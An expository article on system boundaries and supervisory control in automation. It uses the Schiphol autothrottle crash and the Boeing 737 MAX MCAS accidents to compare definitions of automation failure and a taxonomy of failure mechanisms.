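# System boundaries and supervisory control in automated systems

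## Automation, supervisors and system boundaries

Automation is the use of a machine to perform a function that a person could perform or once did. Autopilots, power-station control systems and warehouse robots are familiar examples, and software agents built on language models are recent ones. With most of these machines, a person sets the goal, watches the machine work and steps in when it goes wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control.

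When automation causes harm, investigators, courts and newspapers ask whether "the automation failed". Their answer depends on what they count as part of the automation. One analyst may count only the software, while another may include the sensors that feed it, the people at the controls, or the companies and regulators behind them. The system boundary is the line between what an analyst counts as the system and what they count as its surroundings, and people often choose it without noticing.

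### Three ways to define automation

The word "automation" has no single agreed meaning. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, distinguishes three definitions and their uses.

The first definition is based on technological ability and separates mechanisms that follow fixed rules from systems that learn. It suits engineers who want to point out what a new machine can do and what new concerns it raises, and some of them distinguish "automation" from "autonomy" for this reason. The second definition covers any device that can function without continuous input from an operator. It is useful for studying workplaces, where such a device causes different problems from a tool that stops when the operator lets go. The third definition covers any function a machine performs that a person could conceivably perform. It emphasizes the relation between people and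 machines, and the expectations people form of a machine by comparing it with themselves.

The definitions can classify the same device differently. A pocket calculator does sums that a person could do, so it is automation under the third definition, but it does nothing until somebody presses the keys, so it hardly qualifies under the second. The third definition is also the least likely to become outdated, as Chiou notes, because it applies whether relays, a computer program or a trained neural network does the work. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, gives a slightly narrower version that covers only functions a human formerly carried out.

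### Supervisory control

The idea of supervisory control comes from an analogy with an office. A manager gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to apply the analogy to machines. The standard early statement is *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts for the US National Research Council.

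Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop, meaning that it measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense complex data into a display, or expand an operator's command into detailed actions, even with no immediate feedback. The practical difference is that a computer in the strict sense can respond to new information with only "blanket authorization" from its supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the two may look the same to the operator, who sees and acts only through the computer.

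Much of the early work concerned robot arms on undersea vehicles, where taking a nut off a bolt on the seabed shows how supervisory control differs from manual control. Under manual control, an operator on a ship moves a joystick, the arm copies the movement, and the operator watches a camera picture and corrects by hand until the nut comes free. Under supervisory control, the operator places the gripper on the nut once and starts a program that turns the nut half a turn, pulls, and measures the resistance. Strong resistance means that the nut is still on the thread, so the program repeats these steps until the resistance is weak. A delay in the link to the ship makes manual control slow and clumsy but hardly affects the program, because its fast corrections all happen at the arm.

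The operator still has work to do, and Sheridan and Hennessy divide it into five tasks:

1. Planning: deciding what the computer should control, and when to shut it down.
2. Instructing: programming those plans into the computer.
3. Monitoring: watching normal operation and adjusting the targets while automatic control continues.
4. Intervening: breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, handle an emergency by hand or make a repair.
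5. Learning: drawing from experience what will improve the next plan.

The tasks feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate within moments. An intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and what the operator learns may change the plan only much later. Lists of the tasks vary a little. The HFES, the professional society for human factors, has published a list of six tasks, which adds diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening.

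Supervisory control demands more thought and less manual and visual skill than manual control, and it is intermittent rather than continuous. Its sophistication varies widely. An old-fashioned lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses "door open" is supervising an automatic door. In a nuclear power plant, electronic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities by inserting control rods or injecting coolant, while human supervisors take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening faults entirely themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy reported the belief of their time that people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for them. Dividing the work this way leaves the supervisor with the rare, hard cases, a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already made famous in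 1983.

### Levels and stages of automation

Supervision can be close or loose. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced the best-known scale for it, which has ten levels. The FAA standard reproduces the scale in a later wording, which comes to this:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Acts on its own, without human intervention |
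| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no assistance |

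The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when a supervisor does not respond, perhaps because they are distracted or asleep. The system withholds the action at level 5 but carries it out at level 6.

A single number describes a whole machine poorly, since a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four stages, each with its own level. Air traffic offers an example of each:

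- Acquiring information: a radar system detects aircraft and puts their positions on a screen.
- Analysing it: a program projects the tracks forward and warns that two aircraft will come too close.
- Deciding: a program recommends that one of them climb.
- Acting: an autopilot flies the climb.

The stages are not fully independent. A machine that selects an action without needing approval must also be able to carry it out, so a very high level of automation at the third stage requires a high level at the fourth. The third stage also raises a difficulty that the second mostly lacks, because a recommendation involves trade-offs as well as facts. Whether two aircraft were on course to collide is a question of fact that somebody can check afterwards. But a controller who would weigh delay against a thinner safety margin differently may reject a recommendation without disputing any fact.

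Levels and stages of automation describe a design, but it is much less certain how well they predict what people will do with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plant, agree with their colleague David Kaber that such models may not describe behaviour in complex systems. They acknowledge a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations.

### Authority and autonomy

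The ten-level scale also combines two properties that are better kept apart. Authority is what a machine may do, and can do, without a person's approval. Autonomy is how much of a task it can work out and keep going without help. A program that works out how a dozen converging aircraft can avoid each other has considerable autonomy, but it has no authority over them if it only displays its solution to a human controller. A household circuit breaker has almost no autonomy but has complete authority to cut the current.

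A system's authority often matters more for safety than its complexity, because authority determines how much harm a mistake can do before anyone intervenes. MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, followed a fairly simple rule but could move the aircraft's tail surface without the pilots' approval.

Several rules in the FAA standard in effect limit the machine's authority, not its capability. The user must stay in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. The machine should not be able to veto the user's actions unless there is too little time for the user to decide. When a task carries greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4 on the scale.

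### Four nested boundaries

No physical mark shows where an automated system ends. An aircraft's flight computer has a metal case, but the case is there for ease of manufacture, and an accident investigator can look beyond it. Chiou treats this as a central difficulty in defining automation failure. Before anyone can say that a system failed, someone has to decide whether "the system" includes people and organisational processes, and who sets the standard it was supposed to meet.

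Four boundaries, each inside the next, cover most of the choices that analysts make:

- The controller is the software or device that turns inputs into commands, without its sensors, actuators or users.
- The automated equipment is the controller together with its sensors, actuators, power supply and data links.
- The human-machine system adds the interface and the people who operate or supervise the equipment.
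- The sociotechnical system adds the organisations that design, certify, deploy and regulate the equipment and train people to use it.

The boundaries are nested, so a wider one contains everything inside a narrower one. Widening the boundary can therefore bring new faults into view, but it never removes any from view.

### An autothrottle with a false altitude

An autothrottle sets an aircraft's engine thrust automatically. During a landing, it should reduce the thrust to idle just before the wheels touch the runway, based on the aircraft's height. This measurement usually comes from a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground. If the altimeter wrongly indicates that the aircraft is at ground level, the autothrottle will cut the thrust while the aircraft is still in the air.

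On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight TK1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed short of the runway on its approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter showed a height of −8 feet, and that the autothrottle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were ready for the final phase of the approach. Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the final report. With the engines at idle and the nose rising, the aircraft lost speed until it stalled.

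If the system boundary is drawn around the controller alone, the autothrottle computer has no fault. An engineer who tested it on a bench with a height input of −8 feet would see it command idle thrust, as its design prescribes at that height.

If the boundary is widened to take in the automated equipment, it includes the broken altimeter, and it becomes true that "the automation failed." The FAA standard uses the term in this wider sense. Under the standard, an automation failure may come from a malfunctioning algorithm or from inaccurate input data. Its example is a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft using two radars, either of which might supply faulty data.

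The human-machine system includes the pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation lists the crew's departure from standard procedures among the causes, chiefly that they neglected or dismissed signs that they should break off the landing. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the same Board, classes the accident as "an automation surprise". It has a chapter on automation training and "buggy mental models", meaning mistaken pictures of how a machine works, which covers what the aircraft's manuals told pilots about the autothrottle. If the manuals and training gave the crew a mistaken picture, the people who wrote them are partly at fault.

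A boundary drawn around the sociotechnical system includes those people and several other contributors. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. James Albright, a pilot who writes accident case studies, adds that radio altimeters were the most frequent maintenance complaint about the type at Turkish Airlines, and that the same aircraft had cut its thrust in this way on two earlier flights. He says Boeing knew that a faulty altimeter could trigger the thrust reduction in flight, but reasoned that the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert the crew. His account is secondary and takes a strong view. He reads the Board as blaming Boeing's design and treating the crew as an afterthought, whereas the Foundation's summary of the same investigation stresses a convergence of circumstances.

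The autothrottle acted on a height reading that put the aircraft below the ground while it was still flying. A check against another source of height could have exposed the error. Yet the lack of an effective check does not count as a controller fault, because the controller met its specification. The weakness was in the specification itself, which people in organisations had written and approved. The flaw therefore mainly concerns the controller, but it is visible only when the system boundary is wide enough to include those organisations.

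The appropriate system boundary depends on the purpose. A programmer verifying code can reasonably stop at the controller, because code can only be checked against the requirements it was given. A mechanic deciding which part to replace also needs to consider the automated equipment. An airline revising its procedures needs to include the crew, and a regulator deciding whether the aircraft type should keep flying needs to know how the manufacturer judged the risk and what earlier flights had revealed. Difficulty arises when someone uses a finding from one boundary to answer a question that belongs to another. For example, a bench test can properly conclude that the autothrottle worked as designed, but that does not show that the aircraft is safe for passengers.

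## The Boeing 737 MAX and the claim that the automation did not fail

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed into farmland near Ejere on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and all 346 people on board the two flights died. On each flight, a single faulty sensor caused a control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The program was following its design, so many people concluded that "the automation" had not failed. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) treats that conclusion as a mistake about system boundaries.

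### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, in reshaped housings. Boeing's early tests showed they pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS was meant to reproduce the feel and pitching behaviour of the older 737, on which the MAX's certification rested.

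MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. The stabiliser's angle determines the attitude the aircraft holds when nobody is pushing or pulling the control column. Pilots adjust this angle, which is called trimming the aircraft, with electric switches on the control wheel or by turning a hand wheel connected to the tail by cables. The column moves a smaller surface, the elevator. When the stabiliser is far out of position, a pilot has to pull hard on the column just to keep the nose level.

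The original logic appears in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which the US National Transportation Safety Board published in September 2019. It ran as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. It took its angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had a second sensor on the other side of the nose, but MCAS did not compare the two.
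3. If the reading exceeded a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose.
4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser back.
5. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches. But if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

When the sensor reads correctly, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and the sequence ends at the fourth step. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the sequence never reaches that step, and a new cycle begins each time the pilot corrects the trim.

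### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the crash, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the replacement had an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test did not detect.

A different crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening and encountered the same fault. The captain noticed the aircraft was trimming itself nose down and turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel until landing. They reported several malfunctions to the maintenance staff, but did not mention the cutout switches or the stall warning that had run throughout the flight.

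The next morning, the stick shaker, a stall warning device that loudly rattles the control column, started as the nose wheel left the runway. Alerts then showed that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, followed by a warning about a pressure difference in the system that gives the controls their feel. The bad sensor caused all of these warnings because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate the other values. No alert identified the sensor, and the manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

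The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer had trouble finding. Meanwhile, the flaps came up and MCAS ran for ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which happened to disable MCAS, but about two minutes later they were retracted again. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of this second retraction. Barshi and colleagues point out that the flight could have landed safely with the flaps out.

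For the next five minutes the captain used his trim switches to reverse each nose-down movement. Dekker and Woods write that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with those switches, but KNKT's figures only partly support this. In one case MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.19 to 4.67 units on the trim scale in six seconds, and the captain took about eight seconds to bring it back to 6.27. MCAS was somewhat faster, but the captain could still counter it because using the switches also stopped MCAS.

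After 21 MCAS activations, the captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning the trim. The first officer used the trim switches too briefly, mostly for one or two seconds at a time. In less than a minute the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, near the nose-down end of its range, while he pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms) of force. The aircraft hit the water seconds later.

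Pulling back on the column might well have seemed the right response. Barshi and colleagues explain that a switch at the base of the column normally stops the electric trim when a pilot pulls against it. Pulling back therefore works if the autopilot is trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled that switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back did not stop MCAS from trimming the nose down, and the crew had no way to tell whether the autopilot or MCAS was causing the unwanted trim.

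### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second crew had more information because the FAA had issued an emergency directive after the Lion Air crash. The directive described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim. In it, the FAA told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, set the cutout switches to "cutout" and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

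The main events below come from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB). On the report's trim scale, 0 is fully nose down and 4 is neutral. The aircraft took off with its trim at 5.6.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor reading begins to diverge and soon reaches 74.5°, against about 15° on the right; left stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
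| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages on the third attempt, for about half a minute | falls to 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | Flaps up, autopilot off: MCAS acts for 9 seconds | falls to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; captain stops it by trimming nose up for 9 seconds | 2.3 at the end |
| 05:40:38 | Crew most likely move the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
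| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, which has no effect | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | With electric trim apparently back on, MCAS acts for about 5 seconds | falls to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | |

The crew used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, and the switches stopped it. But they also left the stabiliser stuck well below neutral, because the captain had cancelled MCAS's second movement of it but not the first. The switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so the crew could move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel. This was difficult because the stabiliser is large and they had to turn it against the force of the air.

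Speed increased this force. While the switches were off, the aircraft alternately climbed and sank as the pilots pulled with 80 to 110 pounds of force, and the nose rose only when both pulled. The aircraft was not in a sustained dive during this time, although Dekker and Woods say the wheel was ineffective because of the speed of the dive that MCAS had commanded. The engines had stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight, and the airspeed rose from 332 knots at cutout to more than 360, above the aircraft's limit of 340. EAIB traces part of this to the same sensor, which made the airspeeds on the two sides disagree. That disagreement left the autothrottle without valid commands, and the crew received no explicit alert about it.

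About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two very short nose-up inputs on the electric trim, which would have required the cutout switches to be back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time. The aircraft ended up more than 40 degrees nose down at about 500 knots.

### What the safety assessment assumed

Before an aircraft is certified, its manufacturer lists what could go wrong and classifies each hazard by severity. The classes, from least to most severe, are "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and more severe hazards have stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". According to the NTSB, that meant an event of remote probability that could reduce control capability or redundancy, or add to the crew's workload. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds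 in 2016, its pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the class unchanged.

The classification depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing used four assumptions, which were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unintended input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
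- Pilots would act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by trimming or otherwise.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing tested its pilots' response in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the broken sensor that could cause this, so the stick shaker stayed still and no speed or altitude alerts appeared. The test therefore showed how pilots deal with a runaway stabiliser on its own, but not whether they would recognise one while a stall warning was shaking the column and their instruments contradicted each other.

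The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It compared Boeing's assumptions with what the crews did on the two accident flights and on the earlier Lion Air flight that landed. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the certification assumptions and what happened in the cockpit.

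Boeing was using the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. The FAA's guidance let other manufacturers make similar assumptions and did not cover how to allow for several alerts at once. The NTSB therefore wrote most of its seven recommendations to cover certification in general. It asked for better ways to check what pilots will do, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Neither concern was new. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

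### What failed at each boundary

The controller did not malfunction. Its software received a high angle-of-attack reading with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and commanded nose-down trim as designed. In *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, Bergstra and Burgess (2020) describe four possible flaws in the process that produced the software, but they were outsiders relying on public claims. Even if they are right, the people who specified and built the program were responsible for those flaws, as with the Schiphol autothrottle.

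The automated equipment did fail, because it includes the sensors. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft gave false readings from the day it was installed. The NTSB found that the vane on the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. If the sensors count as part of MCAS, the automation failed on both flights.

The human-machine system failed too, and some of its faults were in the interface. No alert identified the sensor as the source of the problem. Boeing had intended the aircraft to display an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but Dekker and Woods report that it did not work on 80% of the 737 MAX fleet. The cutout switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The crews also made errors. The Lion Air captain handed over the aircraft without saying that he had been trimming against MCAS for minutes, and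 neither he nor the first officer identified a runaway stabiliser.

The list is much longer at the sociotechnical boundary. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, named nine contributing factors. The KNKT sent recommendations to the airline, its maintenance company, the air traffic service, a US sensor workshop, Boeing and the aviation authorities of both countries. Faulkner and Nicholson (2020), in *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy*, stress how small technical changes accumulated under economic pressure until a machine was competing with its operators for control, a process that on their account did not require any single decision to be reckless.

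Investigators disagreed about how widely to draw the system boundary. Ethiopia's report blamed Boeing alone, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The BEA (2023), France's accident investigation bureau, agreed with the Ethiopian report's conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew, especially between the loss of the vane and the first MCAS activation. This would widen the boundary without changing the finding about MCAS.

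### Dekker and Woods's argument

Dekker and Woods begin with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 about "literal-minded" machines. A literal-minded machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is actually in. A thermostat beside a warm lamp will let a cold room get colder, and by its own measurement it is controlling the temperature perfectly. The rest of the argument can be set out in steps:

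1. An automated system acts on its model of the world and cannot tell when that model is wrong.
2. Sensors break, software has hidden dependencies, and situations arise that designers did not expect. Sooner or later the model will be wrong.
3. A machine with enough authority will then do harm unless someone notices and redirects it.
4. A supervisor can do so only with information about what the machine is doing and a workable means of changing it.
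5. Engineers treated the control software alone as "the MCAS system", and left its sensors, alerts and supervisory controls outside.
6. They therefore did not see the integrated whole. They overestimated its reliability and underestimated how much supervision it needed.

The MAX flights illustrate the first four steps well. On the Ethiopian aircraft, MCAS was responding to a false input showing an angle of attack of more than 70 degrees. The supervisors on both flights lacked information, and those on the second had no easy way to stop MCAS without losing their own electric trim. Dekker and Woods call such automation "strong, silent, difficult to direct".

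The fifth step, about what the engineers counted as the system, is the weakest. Dekker and Woods cite no design document for it. They also write that MCAS was not part of the aircraft's safety case. That is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's review of Boeing's safety analysis of the stabiliser trim, which found that the analysis included MCAS hazards. Boeing also took the supervisors into account, since pilots were essential to the "major" classification.

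Boeing's assessment used two different system boundaries. Boeing included the pilots when it judged how much harm MCAS could do, but left out the sensor failure and its alerts when it tested how those pilots would respond. It therefore relied on pilot responses tested under conditions that a real sensor failure would never produce. This supports Dekker and Woods's conclusion about overestimated reliability, though by a slightly different route, since an engineer can make the same mistake even after including the human in the system diagram.

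### Was it an ordinary design error?

One reply is that the MAX case requires no new theory of supervision, because the plane's designers made a familiar mistake that engineers know how to fix. They let a powerful function depend on one sensor. Dekker and Woods themselves report that a Boeing employee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and that the company's test pilots dismissed the concern.

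This account of the two crashes is largely right. The left and right sensors differed by 21 degrees on one aircraft and by up to 59 on the other, so even a crude comparison would have kept MCAS from activating. Boeing's revised software makes that comparison and lets MCAS activate only if the sensors agree. The company said in 2019 that its changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again.

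The comparison was only part of the repair. The new MCAS also acts only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override it with the control column. These two changes limit the machine's authority so that a supervisor can overcome it when the input is wrong. The input can still be wrong because redundant sensors can fail together, as the blocked airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 did in 2009. Even with MCAS switched off, a crew with one bad sensor would still get a stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds.

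The reply also does not explain why nobody required a second sensor. The severity class determined how strict the requirements were, and the assumption that pilots would promptly correct the trim kept the class at "major". The missing redundancy therefore resulted at least partly from overconfidence in pilots' supervision.

Dekker and Woods add that treating each such accident as a separate design error prevents people from learning the general lesson. The Schiphol crash partly supports them, since it too began with one false reading, and a better altimeter would not have fixed MCAS. But their article examines only the two MAX crashes in detail. It makes a good case that this kind of failure can recur with different sensors and functions. Its claim that the risk is growing "out of control" is much less well supported, because it gives no figures on how often such failures happen.

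### Did a trained crew have a way out?

The other reply is that the pilots could have saved both aircraft. One crew landed safely with the same fault the day before the first crash. On the accident flight, the captain kept the aircraft under control through 21 MCAS activations, and continuing to respond the same way would have given the crew more time. The NTSB objected to Ethiopia's finding about missing documentation for crews, because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months before the second crash.

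This does mean the situations were recoverable, at least for a while. The Ethiopian captain could have trimmed further nose up before his crew used the cutout switches, and a longer trim input after the electric trim came back might have helped. Less thrust would have made the trim wheel easier to turn by hand. Investigators are right to study these points, since crews flying other aircraft may also face a bad sensor.

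Dekker and Woods object that analysts who find such an escape route have time and knowledge that the crew lacked. That is a fair warning about blame, but it does not answer the claim that better training would have helped. The stronger answer is that the aircraft's safety depended on ordinary crews rescuing it reliably, with all the alerts that the failure brings. It was not enough that a supervisor could rescue it by choosing the right actions in the right order. One of the three crews that encountered this failure landed the aircraft.

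Even that crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The captain turned the electric trim off, then on, then off again, and according to the NTSB the crew worked through three checklists before flying on by hand. Their landing shows that the malfunction was survivable, but it gives little support to the assumption behind the "major" classification, which was that pilots would find the right response immediately.

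## Competing definitions of automation failure

A program that follows its design can still cause an accident, as MCAS did. Human-factors researchers disagree about whether to call that an automation failure. The disagreement affects their experiments because anyone studying how people cope when automation fails must first decide which failures to show them. If those failures are unrealistic, the results may not hold in a real cockpit or control room.

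A 2024 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* was devoted to this argument. It opened with Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. Fifteen commentaries followed, including one by Chiou and one by Dekker and Woods on the 737 MAX, and Skraaning and Jamieson then replied to them all.

### The narrow definition

Under the narrow definition, automation fails only when the automation itself malfunctions, such as when a program crashes or calculates a wrong result. A broken sensor or a jammed valve elsewhere in the plant does not count.

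One experiment made this definition controversial. Skraaning and Jamieson put eight crews of professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator, where a computer carried out some or all of an operating procedure. In every scenario a relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. Skraaning and Jamieson compared four degrees of automation and did not find the loss of performance at high automation that the psychologist Christopher Wickens had predicted. Wickens and his colleagues objected, among other criticisms, that the failure was in the valve, not the automation.

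The narrow definition is precise, since two researchers can usually agree on whether a program malfunctioned, but it covers only a small part of the problems operators face. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) reports that hardware faults mostly arise in sensors and actuators, while failures in the calculation are rare. In the simulator, the crews lost the automation's help even though its software was sound. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who shares most of Wickens's other criticisms of the experiment, accepts the stuck valve as representative of many automation failures.

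Barrett Caldwell, an engineer who studies spaceflight operations, objects to the definition on logical grounds because it separates the automation itself from the displays, forecasts and advice that support its user. He argues that this separation makes sense only at level 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where the machine runs without any human involvement. At levels 2 to 9, he says, the exchange with a person is part of what the machine does.

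### The broad definition

In 2017 Angelia Sebok and Wickens defined failure much more broadly, as any automation behaviour that the operator did not expect. This definition has some appeal because a surprised pilot may be in difficulty even if every part of the aircraft is working, and an experimenter can detect surprise without examining any code.

The broad definition is problematic because it makes failure depend on what the operator knows. In Caldwell's example, a student pilot confuses a rate of descent with an angle of descent. The autopilot's behaviour will surprise the student, but nothing is wrong with the autopilot. An experienced pilot can make a similar mistake by carrying over habits from an older aircraft, which psychologists call negative transfer of training. People learn to use a machine partly by correcting their mistaken expectations of it, so the broad definition would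 count much ordinary learning as a series of machine failures.

It also leaves out failures that people have learned to expect. A driver who knows that lane-keeping stops working in heavy snow will not be surprised when it does, but the car has stopped steering itself.

Skraaning and Jamieson's practical concern is that if every unwelcome surprise counts as an automation failure, two experiments on "automation failure" may have almost nothing in common. They wanted a concept broad enough to cover what happens in complex workplaces but specific enough for researchers to agree on what an experiment had tested.

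### Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy

Skraaning and Jamieson reviewed three aviation events, including the 737 MAX accidents, that did not fit the narrow definition, and drew up a taxonomy rather than another one-sentence definition.

The taxonomy sorts mechanisms, which are characteristic patterns of behaviour in an unfolding event. For example, a wrongly configured sensor may make an automatic system behave erratically. The mechanism does not include why somebody configured the sensor wrongly or how the operators responded. A single accident can contain several mechanisms.

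Three classes come under the heading of "automation-induced human performance challenges", meaning difficulties that the automation creates for the people working with it.

Elementary automation failures are isolated faults that remove some of the automation's functions. Examples include a loss of electrical power and an instrument fault that disables a single automatic function. On Midwest Express flight 490, ice on the instruments left the aircraft without a reliable airspeed reading. This class is the closest to the narrow definition, though it includes some faults outside the software.

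Systemic automation failures arise from how components, software and automatic functions interact. The automation may work as intended but in conditions it was not designed for. It may also fail to detect a broken component and keep operating toward its normal goal, or compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices it. MCAS is an example of a systemic failure because correct software acted on a false reading.

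Breakdowns in human-automation interaction come from a mismatch between the automation's design and its users. Many involve modes, which are settings that change how a machine behaves. For example, an aircraft may enter a mode that the pilots did not expect or cannot see. Other breakdowns occur when operators cannot recognise that the automation has failed or find out what it is set to achieve, or when the design divides authority badly between person and machine.

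The remaining group, human and organisational slips and misconceptions, falls outside the heading. It includes accidentally switching automation on or off, as happened on Eastern Air Lines flight 401. It also includes misunderstandings caused by poor training, and problems caused by fatigue or by an organisation's policies on using automation.

The psychologist Shayne Loft asked how to tell some of these classes apart, such as when unreliable advice from a machine could be either an elementary failure or an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that an elementary failure involves a loss of function, while an interaction breakdown reflects a weakness in the design of the interaction. The two may affect the operator in the same way.

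Loft also distinguished hidden modes from hidden flaws in the logic, which count as systemic, on the grounds that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, however unwisely, but create logical flaws by accident. This makes some events hard to classify, because a flight recorder can show that an aircraft changed mode without the crew noticing, but not whether the designers meant it to.

### The taxonomy applied to three accidents

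Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Schiphol, is a good test of these definitions because several things went wrong at once. The autothrottle cut the thrust because the left radio altimeter gave a false reading.

The autopilot, however, was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working, so it kept following the descent path. Van Paassen and colleagues describe the automation on older aircraft such as the 737 as "notoriously fragmented". Each function worked as designed for its own height reading, but together they were flying the aircraft towards a stall.

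The Dutch Safety Board found that the crew had some indication of this. The display showed "RETARD", the name of the mode that reduces thrust for landing. But the aircraft had joined the descent path from above, so it needed little thrust at first and the idle engines did not look wrong. At about 460 feet the stall warning went off, and the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the crew applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft was too low to recover.

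Skraaning and Jamieson classify this accident as a systemic failure because the automation worked as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for. They also classify it as an interaction breakdown because the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. The altimeter fault could count as an elementary failure too, if the sensor is part of the automation.

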